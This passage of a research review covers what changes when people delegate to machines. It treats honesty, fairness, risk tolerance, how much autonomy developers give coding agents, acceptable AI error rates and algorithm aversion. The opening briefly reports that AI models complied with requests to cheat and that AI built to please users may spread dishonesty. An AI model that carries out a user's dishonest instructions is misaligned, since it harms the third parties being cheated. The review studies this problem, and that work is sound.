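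Models in use at the end of 2026 may behave differently. They could well refuse more often, as developers have had two years to work on the problem. But the comparison among the four models gives no particular reason for optimism, because the oldest of them responded best to reminders. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonest behaviour will increase as people delegate more, because developers design AI systems to please their users. This argument about incentives needs testing on current models.

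### When programming a machine makes people fairer

Earlier research points the other way. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) ran five experiments, most of them about self-driving cars, with 1,225 volunteers. Participants faced a social dilemma, in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. They could run the car's air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to help the environment. Those who programmed the car in advance cooperated more than those who decided as they went along, as a driver would.

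*Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (Army Research Laboratory, 2019) reports that Gratch had expected the opposite. Research on human intermediaries had suggested that people would show less concern for others when acting through a machine. The team's explanation is that a driver notices the immediate reward at each choice, whereas someone writing a program thinks about the whole journey and gives more weight to what is good for everybody.

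The separate experiments described in Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* make this more convincing. The effect didn't depend on how much participants initially valued other people's interests. Programming made short-term rewards less prominent in people's minds, as the explanation requires. People still cooperated more when they could reprogram the car along the way, so the effect wasn't just due to being stuck with an early decision. They also adjusted their programs to how the other participants behaved. The last experiment found the same result using an abstract dilemma instead of cars.

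The same team had found something similar in bargaining games. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), people either played directly or specified how a software agent should play for them. One of the games was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split some money and a responder can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Across the experiments, people were fairer when they programmed an agent than when they played directly, but they were less fair towards someone who was represented by an agent.

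De Melo and colleagues attribute the improvement to an effect economists already knew from the strategy method, in which people make every decision in advance, as Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers did. Someone who decides about all possible offers at once, rather than responding to a single low one, needs a consistent rule, and a social norm such as an even split is an obvious candidate. A meta-analysis of ultimatum games, which de Melo and colleagues cite, found that under this method people offer more and are more likely to reject unfair offers. However, an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma and the chicken game found no difference.

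Other research broadly supports the finding that machines can make people more cooperative. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* reports that people who programmed a self-driving car in advance cooperated more often than people who interacted directly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a benefit from delegation in a game where a group has to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. But De Melo and colleagues describe an older negotiation study in which people were more demanding through a software representative than in person. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that dealing with an artificial agent can change which negotiating tactics people endorse, often dramatically, which suggests that the fairness of people's instructions is not very stable.

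### Why the experiments disagree

De Melo's participants specified a policy in advance and behaved better, but deciding in advance can't be enough on its own to improve behaviour. Köbis's participants also decided in advance, by writing a rule for each number on a die. This is almost a textbook case of the strategy method, and it made people less honest than reporting roll by roll.

Requiring people to spell out their instructions may make them more honest. Of the three groups that instructed simple software, the one that wrote rules was the most honest and the only one that had to think through each case. People who set a dial never have to decide that a one should become a six, so nothing prompts them to think of a norm about honest reporting. On this view, an interface that accepts a vague goal loses the benefit.

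The other obvious difference is that the social dilemmas and bargaining games involved another participant, who was affected by the outcome and could respond. A selfish program might provoke selfishness in return, and a stingy offer in the ultimatum game might be rejected, so some of the apparent fairness could be prudence. De Melo and colleagues also used the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer, which removes that reason for generosity. In the die-roll task, nobody could respond, and cheating took money only from the research budget.

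The tax study is a partial test because its victim couldn't respond. About 22% of the tax instructions asked for some cheating, compared with 25% in the die-roll task. The two tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but people don't seem to have been much more honest when the money came from a well-liked charity instead of from researchers. If the counterpart matters, it may be because it can respond or because people picture a particular person, not merely because somebody loses money.

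Different starting points could also explain, more simply, part of the disagreement between the two lines of research. When people reported their own rolls, 95% were already honest, so delegation could hardly have made them more honest. In a social dilemma, many people are selfish when they act for themselves, so there is room for delegation to improve their behavior.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people a goal dial in a social dilemma, or a responsive counterpart in the die-roll task. For now, the best guess is that people behave well through machines when they have to specify what the machine will do to someone they have in mind, and badly when they can name a profitable goal and leave the rest unspecified. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly argues that AI's effect on cooperation depends on the structure of the interaction, the machine's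 position in the group and the institutions around it.

### Follow-ups in 2026

No independent team seems to have repeated the die-roll experiments yet. Their support comes from the same project, where study 2 closely reproduced study 1 and study 4 reproduced the compliance gap using a different task. Work published in 2026 builds on the results more than it tests them.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model of what happens when people can choose machines that act morally on their behalf. It excludes the mechanism that Köbis and colleagues proposed by assuming that people feel no better or worse about a wrong because a machine commits it. A moral machine changes only which actions are possible, and therefore how others respond and who profits. In the model, a machine that makes people more cooperative at first can gradually make cooperative preferences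 rarer, until fewer people want such a machine. If that is right, a short experiment like de Melo's could show a real improvement that wouldn't last. The paper presents no data on whether this happens.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people how socially appropriate various choices were in two economic games. In the dictator game, they considered an unfair offer even less appropriate from a machine acting on someone's behalf than from a human. In the ultimatum game, they considered rejecting an unfair offer no more appropriate for a machine than for a person. These norms were at least as strict for machines as for people, yet principals in the tax task asked for slightly less honesty from a machine than from a person. People who delegate an unfair task to a machine because they believe others will mind it less are probably mistaken.

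## Whether people take more risk when something else acts

A developer who lets a coding agent delete records without a backup is taking a chance that the records are duplicates, not asking the agent to cheat. She might accept worse odds from the agent than from herself because the agent's risk doesn't feel like her own, even if her morals haven't changed. Or she might be more careful because she knows less about what the agent has checked.

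Risk tolerance is a person's willingness to accept an uncertain outcome in place of a certain one. Suppose someone has £150 at stake and can either keep £100 for certain or take a gamble, with a two-in-three chance of keeping all £150 and a one-in-three chance of losing it. The gamble is also worth £100 on average, so a risk-neutral person wouldn't mind which she got. A risk-averse person prefers the sure £100 and might even settle for £80 to avoid the gamble. The £20 she gives up is then a measure of her caution. A risk-seeking person would give up the gamble only for more than £100.

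*Who's been framed?* reports an experiment in which participants chose between a sure option and a gamble, with the sure option described either as keeping £100 or as losing £50. When participants chose for themselves, they gambled in 36.5% of trials with the "keeping" wording and 60.9% with the "losing" wording. When they chose for somebody else, they gambled in 39.9% and 57.9%. The wording therefore changed the gambling rate by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with about three for whose money was at stake.

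"Something else acts" can describe three different situations, and results from one don't automatically apply to the others.

| Situation | Who decides how much risk to take | Whose money or data is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risk for someone else | The human agent | The other person's |
| Letting someone else choose | A human or machine agent | The principal's |
| Setting a machine's risk level | The principal, in advance | The principal's, and often other people's |

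The developer is usually in the last situation, but most of the research is about choosing for someone else.

### Choosing risk for someone else

Polman and Wu pooled studies of risky choices made for others in *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020). They found that people take slightly more risk for others than for themselves, with an average effect of d = 0.10, where d is the difference between the average choices for others and for oneself, divided by how much people's choices typically vary. At that size, a randomly chosen person deciding for someone else would take more risk than a randomly chosen person deciding for themselves about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

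Some effects are larger than the average and in the opposite direction. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, notes that Polman and Wu's effects ranged from −0.66 to −0.78 in studies where people imagined high-stakes decisions.

A meta-analysis by Pavel Atanasov, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), covered 18 studies and 4,784 people. On average, people were slightly more risk-averse when choosing for others than for themselves (d = 0.15). The difference came from choices that involved a possible loss (d = 0.33). There was no reliable difference when the choices involved only gains.

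Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference (g = 0.009, where g is d with a correction for small samples). But the kind of decision mattered:

| Kind of decision | Difference (positive means more risk for others) |
|---|---|
| Relationships, such as asking someone out | 0.55 |
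| Medical | −0.27 |
| Financial | 0.01 |
| Any decision described as a loss | −0.26 |

All of the relationship studies used or adapted one set of scenarios, so their result is less general than it appears. The financial result comes almost entirely from small sums, often less than ten units of currency when the payments were real, so it is not a reliable guide to how a fund manager treats a pension.

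One explanation for these patterns is that people feel less about somebody else's gamble. If fear makes us avoid gambles when we could win and take them when we are trying to escape a loss, a calmer chooser should be closer to risk-neutral in both cases. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* reports results that fit this account. Risk-averse participants took more risk for a stranger than for themselves, and risk-seeking participants took less, though neither happened when they chose for a friend. Noise can produce part of such a pattern, because if researchers sort people by the choices they made for themselves, those with the most extreme results will tend to look more moderate on any second measurement.

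Another explanation is that people expect to be held accountable for the outcome. Batteux and colleagues found too few experiments on accountability to analyse, but they describe one by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk with somebody else's investment than with their own, unless they were accountable for the decision. Batteux and colleagues also cite research in which doctors chose more cautiously for patients than for themselves because they feared legal consequences.

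Mayiwar tested whether people who make decisions for others as part of their job show larger differences between the risks they take for themselves and for others. The four experiments had 1,337 Norwegian participants, including financial advisers at a trade union and leaders at a municipality and a hospital. The advisers chose between a safe and a risky pension plan, either for themselves or for a client. The municipal and hospital leaders faced choices about layoffs, affecting either themselves or a colleague. None of these groups consistently took more or less risk for others than for themselves, although describing the options as losses made people take more risk every time. The experiments were large enough to detect effects as big as those Polman and Wu reported for high-stakes scenarios, but not an average effect of 0.10.

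So a human contractor would probably be about as careful with the developer's records as with his own, and perhaps a little more so because there is something to lose. We can learn from this how human agents treat a principal's risks, but not what risks a principal is willing to let an agent take.

### Letting someone else choose

Investors give up the choice of risk when they hand their money to a fund manager. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues let people delegate investment decisions to an algorithm or to finance professionals. People preferred the algorithm to professionals whose pay was aligned with the client's interests, and preferred those professionals to ones who received a fixed payment.

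People delegated more if they trusted the agent, and also if they tended to shift blame onto others. The second finding suggests that delegation eases discomfort about bad investments as well as unfair decisions. People who made better investment decisions delegated less.

In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) ran an experiment in which young adults could tie their earnings to a human fund manager or to an investment algorithm. The participants showed no preference for either and cared mainly about the returns.

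Filiz, Judek and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite in *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors*. Their participants had to spread money across investments, either themselves or through a robo-adviser, a program that invests on a client's behalf. The program always chose the option with the highest expected payment, and participants could see that it was very efficient, yet they used it in only about 40% of cases.

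But Germann and Merkle's participants chose between a machine and another person, while Filiz and colleagues' participants chose between a machine and themselves. The 40% figure may therefore reflect people's preference for making their own decisions, which would have kept them from using an excellent human adviser too.

Willingness to delegate is also different from willingness to take risk. One investor may hire a manager to get a safer portfolio than she would choose herself, while another may hire one to get a riskier portfolio and have someone else to blame if it fails.

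### Setting a machine's strategy in advance

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested a situation closer to the developer's. Six players each started with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 units by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it.

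If every player contributes a fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player has a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. The group therefore does better when everyone contributes, although each player would like the others to cover the cost.

Some groups played by hand. In others, every player chose one of five ready-made software agents, which were identified only by letters and ranged from one that never contributed to one that always contributed 4. In a third set of groups, players programmed their own agents by setting an opening contribution and rules for responding to what the rest of the group had contributed.

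| How the group played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| By hand | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Through ready-made agents | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Through agents they programmed | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Three people and three agents together | 11 of 16 (69%) |

People who delegated mostly avoided the greediest strategies, and only about 8% programmed an agent that never contributed. But there were so few groups that the difference in success could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it may have little to do with machines. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite work by Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani, who found that delegation raised contributions in similar games between people. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the agents helped by holding players to a plan, so that nobody could stop contributing because they were greedy or angry at someone who had contributed too little.

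Most players who had used an agent said they would rather play for themselves next time. Players also tended to think badly of the agents. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people believed humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

A larger follow-up did not find the same benefit. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran the game online with 115 groups of four and a target of 80. They also cut the chance of losing everything after a failure from 90% to 50%, so the game closely resembles a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. If everyone in a group pays an equal share of the target, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each has a 50% chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 20 on average.

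In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that used agents reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 that played by hand. The difference came from the version in which players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, where 91% of groups playing by hand succeeded but only about half of those using agents did. When the only options were 0, 2 and 4, the success rates did not reliably differ.

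The groups using agents weren't trying to take more risk. Their members contributed more often than people who played by hand, and with three options they paid in an average of about 92 units when 80 would have been enough. Their problem was imprecision, because an agent follows rules that its principal wrote before the game began, whereas someone playing by hand can see in round nine that the fund is six units short and make up the difference. Most of the agents' rules responded to other players' contributions, but some groups still paid far too much and others missed the target.

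I would expect this to happen outside the laboratory too.

Someone who delegates to a machine can face more risk without becoming more willing to gamble, simply because she set its instructions before she knew what would happen.

After the first game, Terrucha and colleagues ran an unannounced second one and let the principals reprogram their agents. Those whose groups had failed raised their contributions much more than those whose groups had succeeded. Among groups that played without agents, those that had failed tended to contribute less in the second game than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that people who played through agents blamed a teammate's low contributions on badly written rules rather than stinginess.

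### How much autonomy developers accept

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft what they wanted AI to do in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models sorted the 1,535 answers by the most autonomy each would allow, and two researchers checked a sample. In the typical answer, AI could produce the work, but the developer had to approve it before it took effect. About a quarter of the answers allowed more autonomy, with 10% letting AI proceed unless the developer stopped it and 16% accepting full automation.

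More risk-tolerant developers accepted more autonomy. Developers whose risk tolerance was one standard deviation higher had about 40% higher odds of accepting AI work without required approval, which would turn a 26% share into roughly 33%. However, the survey treated risk tolerance as part of a developer's disposition towards AI. People who are comfortable with the risks of AI unsurprisingly let it do more, but this doesn't show that they would also choose the gamble over the sure £100.

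Developers who felt more accountable for a task were somewhat less willing to let AI produce the work rather than only make suggestions. A one-standard-deviation increase in accountability multiplied the odds by 0.82, which would lower a 50% chance to 45%. But accountability had no clear relationship with the overall level of autonomy, or with whether developers gave up the right to approve the result. Choudhuri and colleagues tested several predictors at each of these steps, so a single modest result could be due to chance.

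If the result is real, it seems to conflict with the investment research, where people inclined to shift blame delegated more. The difference may be that delegation is less attractive as a way to avoid blame when the person delegating remains responsible. An investor can tell herself that the fund manager chose badly, but a developer who approves an agent's code is still responsible for it. As one of the Microsoft developers said of code review, "marking my approval puts my name on it".

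The task and developer characteristics that Choudhuri and colleagues measured explained only about 7% of the variation. Accounting for other stable differences between developers raised this to 49%. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the autonomy people gave their coding agents varied more between developers than between development activities.

Broad categories such as testing or documentation may hide differences between particular actions, though. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The students wanted approval most strongly before it emailed a professor (4.65 out of 5). They were less worried when it checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, even though the researchers considered the stakes higher. A student can inspect the agent's answer before acting on it, but can't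 take back an email. The study had only one task of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of embarrassment at a professor seeing the mistake.

### Comparing the same person's choices

No participant in these experiments chose between a sure sum and a gamble and then set a machine's choice between the same two options. The collective-risk experiments used real machine agents, but they compared different people, and those who delegated also had to make all their decisions in advance. The Microsoft survey measured how much autonomy developers would accept from AI, but not what risks they take when they do the work themselves.

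A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Participants could choose between £100 and the two-in-three chance of £150 once for themselves, once as an instruction to a human agent and once as an instruction to a machine agent. The order would be random, and one decision would be paid for real. S, H and M would be the shares who chose the gamble in each case. Participants would have to make all three decisions in advance, so that an effect of timing wasn't mistaken for an effect of delegating.

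The idea that people accept more risk because they can blame a machine is so far inferred from how they behave with human agents and from who chooses to delegate investments. The idea that they become more cautious when an agent could lose something is a weaker inference, because it comes from people deciding about somebody else's money or health. A developer who hands over her own database still bears much of the loss herself.

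## How many errors people accept from a machine

When researchers ask people how often a machine may be wrong, the answers are usually strict. In spring 2025, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden, and they report the results in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026). It described three tasks: deciding whether a patient with chest pain needs a referral, doing the same for a sore throat, and spotting a heart attack on an ECG. For each one, respondents saw how well people currently do the job, then gave the largest number of cases that an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily. These were the results for chest pain:

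| | Nurse's performance | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, out of 100 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Unnecessary referrals, out of 100 patients who don't need one | 66 | 50 | 50 |

The results were similar in the other two cases. Both groups wanted fewer misses and fewer false alarms at once, which is hard to achieve because adjusting a given system to catch more emergencies usually makes it refer more healthy people too. Rasmus Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that a program could catch every serious case by declaring everybody ill, but it would be useless.

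Only 45% of the physicians surveyed (about 225) and 31% of the members of the public surveyed (about 155) replied. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply, though it isn't clear which way that would bias the results.

A bigger difficulty is that respondents saw how many emergencies a nurse misses but set a limit only for the AI. Someone appalled that a nurse misses 16 emergencies in 100 would presumably want a better nurse as well as a better machine. The survey is good evidence that people want AI to improve on current care, but it doesn't show whether they would accept more errors from a person than from a machine.

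### Asking the same question about people

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) compares the error rates that hospital staff would accept from humans and from AI. The researchers' radiology department in Copenhagen had introduced a program that diagnoses knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and it misdiagnosed the first patient. At a morning meeting, the researchers asked staff how often it was acceptable for radiologists and radiographers to make mistakes on this task, and then how often it was acceptable for AI. The average answers from 44 people were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

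The program's error rate was 13% in an earlier test, and human readers' error rate was 10 to 14% in a research setting. The staff had therefore set a limit for their colleagues that was close to the human error rate, but had limited the machine to about half its own rate.

This was an informal poll, however, and the result depends on leaving out a 45th person, who would have accepted errors 30% of the time from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person changes the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the p-value would rise from 0.002 to about 0.07. Everyone also answered the two questions one after the other, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast.

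A much larger survey avoids that problem. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, analysed interviews with a representative sample of 3,086 adults in Germany. After some questions about credit scoring, the researchers randomly assigned each person to answer questions about either computer programs or human experts. The questions covered predictions of whether a job applicant is suitable, whether an offender will reoffend, and whether someone lives healthily. Respondents estimated how many cases in 100 the program or expert would get wrong and then said how many errors would be acceptable.

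Participants expected programs to make about 20 to 30 errors per 100 cases but would accept only 5 to 7. They were nearly as strict with experts. When the task was judging job applicants, they accepted somewhat fewer errors from programs than from experts, but there was no consistent difference for the other predictions. Participants over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from experts than from programs, while younger participants accepted about four more from programs.

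Many respondents also misjudged how accurate existing programs are. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to default than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Schufa, a German credit agency, reports 0.81 for its score. Respondents' estimates implied an average of 0.80, but this was close only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, scores only 0.68, and 61% of respondents overestimated its accuracy.

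Respondents probably didn't understand what their limits would mean in practice. About 21 in every 1,000 people in Germany default on credit in a year. The limits respondents gave would let a program miss one of those 21 and wrongly flag 58 of the other 979. A lender that only just met these limits would therefore turn away nearly three reliable customers for every defaulter it caught.

### Which job, and which errors

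How much error people accept from a machine also depends on the task. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists, about 16% of those invited. Of the respondents, 52% wanted AI that supports a dermatologist's diagnosis to match or beat the best dermatologist, a standard almost no dermatologist could meet. Fewer (38%) wanted the same of AI that helps less specialised staff screen for melanoma.

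*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a similar difference between settings. Of 170 people who answered questions about both settings, 24.1% said it was extremely important that the AI tools they used for work were accurate, and 8.8% said so about tools in their personal life. The survey, from September 2024, didn't define accuracy and had no questions about human errors. The results suggest that people are stricter when mistakes could harm them professionally, but not that they are stricter with machines than with people.

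An error rate also depends on the standard reviewers apply. *One note in three* (2026) examined the notes that three AI products wrote about medical consultations. Changing only the review standard raised the share of notes with a flagged error from 28% to 97%. Two people who both say they would tolerate errors in 5% of notes may therefore want very different products.

People judge some errors more harshly than others, even when everyone agrees that they are errors. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looks for people near a train. They gave it about 95 when it detected everyone perfectly, but around 70 when it missed someone who was barely visible. They minded less when the AI missed people only very briefly.

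### Losing faith after a mistake

The best-known research on this subject concerns what people do after they see a machine fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and used information from real business students' applications to predict how the students had performed relative to their classmates. The researchers told participants that analysts had built a sophisticated statistical model to make the same predictions.

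One group of participants first saw how accurate the model's predictions were for 15 students. A second group made their own 15 predictions and learned how accurate they were, a third saw both sets of predictions, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

Choosing the model would have earned participants about 40 cents more on average. People's predictions had 15 to 29% more error than the model's across the experiments with students, and nearly twice the model's error in a task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, and this was generally true even when they had seen it beat the human. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's.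 Seeing their own mistakes had much less effect on people's confidence in themselves.

In four of the experiments, participants chose between the model's judgement and their own, so the results could have reflected overconfidence. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model and a stranger, and seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. They did seem to choose the model more often than participants in the first experiment, who chose between the model and themselves.

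Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the model's predictions about students were off by about 23 percentile points on average, which is probably worse than people expected from a sophisticated model. But choosing a forecaster they had just seen do worse is hard to defend.

### Why one mistake might matter so much

One explanation is that people expect machines to be flawless and take any mistake as a sign that something is fundamentally wrong. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* calls this the "perfect automation schema". This explanation doesn't fit the German survey very well, because few respondents believed programs were perfect and most expected many errors.

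Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti have a different explanation, described by Chicago Booth. They found that the first unit of error bothers people more than the fifth, and the fifth more than the fifteenth. This could favour humans over algorithms. Suppose someone's annoyance equals the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always wrong by 4 causes an annoyance of 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and wrong by 9 otherwise has a larger average error, 4.5, but causes an average annoyance of 1.5. Someone who feels this way will choose the person, even knowing that the algorithm is more accurate on average.

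In one set of experiments, participants would pay extra for a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect, even if it earned them no more on average. They also relied more on their own predictions when the outcome was harder to predict, even though the algorithm still used the best possible strategy. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be a preference for gambling on a perfect forecast. That preference makes little sense for deleting customer records, because occasional perfect results can't make up for a disastrous error.

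People will also use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly, according to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016).

People's general dislike of machines now looks weaker than it once did. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than one to the alternative about 56% of the time. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies, but responses were more negative in areas like transport and public safety.

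MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. But people were more favourable to AI in their attitudes than in their behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that aversion shrinks in realistic studies. Both meta-analyses mix many kinds of response, so they don't show that people now accept more errors, and the Swedish limits are as recent as 2025.

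### Above-average drivers

Self-driving cars offer a way to test whether people set strict limits on machine errors because they overrate their own skill. An early estimate already put the public's safety requirement for these cars very high (*Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent*, 2018). Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, suspected that people demand so much because they think they drive better than they do. A car slightly safer than the average driver won't appeal to someone who believes she is much safer than average.

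In the first survey by Shariff and colleagues, of 1,745 Americans, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND report estimating that introducing cars at that safety level would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for near-perfect ones.

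Most people can be safer than average if a small number of terrible drivers cause many of the accidents. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* notes that the human average includes impaired drivers and cars more than twenty years old. A sober person with a modern car has good reason to want a self-driving car to be more than 10% safer than that average. In their second survey, Shariff and colleagues therefore asked people what percentage of drivers they were safer than. Only half of drivers can be above the middle of that ranking, yet the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

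In both surveys, people who rated their own driving safety more highly demanded safer self-driving cars. To test whether the higher self-ratings caused the higher demands, the researchers told half of the 1,925 participants in a third study that most people overrate themselves. This lowered participants' ratings of their own safety from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the safety they required of a human ride-sharing driver, but had no clear effect on the safety they required of a self-driving car. Overall, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

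Each participant answered about only one kind of driver, so this 11-point gap provides better evidence of a stricter standard for machines than the Danish poll does. Overconfidence seems to explain little of the gap. Perhaps people find it harder to give up control to software than to another driver, but the experiment didn't test that.

### When a stricter limit makes sense

People may be right to accept fewer errors from a machine than from a person. If a machine's typical error does three times as much damage as a person's, the machine would have to make errors a third as often to cause the same total harm. A machine's errors may also affect many people at once.

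Suppose (all the numbers are invented) that a thousand companies each have an employee who tidies a database every day, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping it. On average, one company loses its data each day. Now suppose all the companies use the same coding agent instead, and on one day in a thousand a flaw makes it wipe every database. The average is still one loss per day, and each company's risk hasn't changed.

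But suppose data recovery firms can handle only 50 cases a day. A loss costs $10,000 if they can recover the data and $100,000 if they can't.

| | A thousand separate employees | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of more than 50 losses in a day | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average cost per day | $10,000 | $95,500 |
| Error rate at which the average cost would be $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 9,550 |

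Here the agent should meet a limit nearly ten times as strict as the employees', because of both repetition and the recovery firms' limited capacity. If that capacity were unlimited, both columns would cost the same and there would be no case for a stricter limit.

A second opinion also adds little if it repeats the errors of the first. If two radiologists each miss 10% of cases independently, together they will miss only 1%. Running the same program twice may not help at all because, as Lenskjold and colleagues note, a program that doesn't learn gives the same answer for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. Coding agents that use generative AI can produce different outputs for the same request, but two runs of one model probably still miss many of the same problems.

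A machine may also do the job more often. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency where AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. Useful approvals increase too, so the rise in harmful ones isn't automatically a reason to tighten the limit.

Some considerations favour a looser limit. Once somebody finds a flaw shared by many machines, one update can fix it in all of them, whereas employees have to learn separately. A machine can also be worth using even if it is no more accurate than people. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* itself says that modest accuracy can still ease workloads and widen access to care.

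A company or regulator responsible for thousands of users therefore has a good reason to be stricter with a shared agent than with an employee. The argument is weaker for the people in the surveys. Passengers were stricter with machines, although a passenger choosing a ride faces the same danger whether or not a fault affects other cars that day. The argument also doesn't justify demanding zero errors. If an AI misses ten emergencies in 100 and a nurse misses 16, rejecting the AI and keeping the nurse leaves six more patients without a referral. That would be reasonable only if the AI's misses were considerably worse.

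### Do people act on their limits?

People demand less accuracy when they have to give up something else to get it. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, Bambauer and Risch describe a survey that asked about 4,000 people to imagine awaiting a decision on a gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. The survey assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker, gave details such as cost, speed and error rate, and let the person switch.

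When an algorithm had a high error rate and cost the same as a human whose accuracy was unknown, 26% chose the algorithm. When the algorithm was cheaper, 42% did. The algorithm's error rate was the same in both cases, so a fixed acceptable error rate can't explain the difference.

When the human and the algorithm were equally accurate, people split about evenly between them. When people didn't know how accurate either was, 65% chose the human. This suggests that people often assume the machine is worse, and that reliable accuracy figures could remove much of the apparent double standard. Stakes made a moderate difference: 56% chose the human for the traffic fine, and 56% chose the algorithm for the gift card. These decisions were imaginary, although making a choice with money at stake is closer to real life than giving a percentage.

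Doctors' use of AI seems roughly consistent with what they say. According to the University of Gothenburg, just over seven in ten of the Swedish physicians had tried chat-based AI tools, but few used them for clinical decisions. Among the Australian dermatologists, 43% had used AI for clinical purposes and only 12% did so regularly. Doctors' strict limits on errors may be one reason, though habit, regulation and a lack of suitable products could also explain the low use.

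An experiment with teachers suggests the opposite. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected scores were 22% further from the right one if the original was labelled as an AI's rather than a person's. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The experts apparently thought the harsh AI was more capable, so they corrected less of its error.

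A limit on how many errors people will accept can affect their behaviour only if they notice the errors. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare problems, so checking a machine's work can become harder as the machine improves. Even someone with a very strict limit may therefore approve a command that exceeds it.

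## Who is held responsible when a delegated action does harm

If the developer approves the deletion and real records are lost, she and her manager have to decide who is responsible. Researchers have asked several thousand people to judge cases like this. Some studies found that participants held the person who used a machine less responsible than someone who acted without one, some found that they held the user more responsible, and some found no difference.

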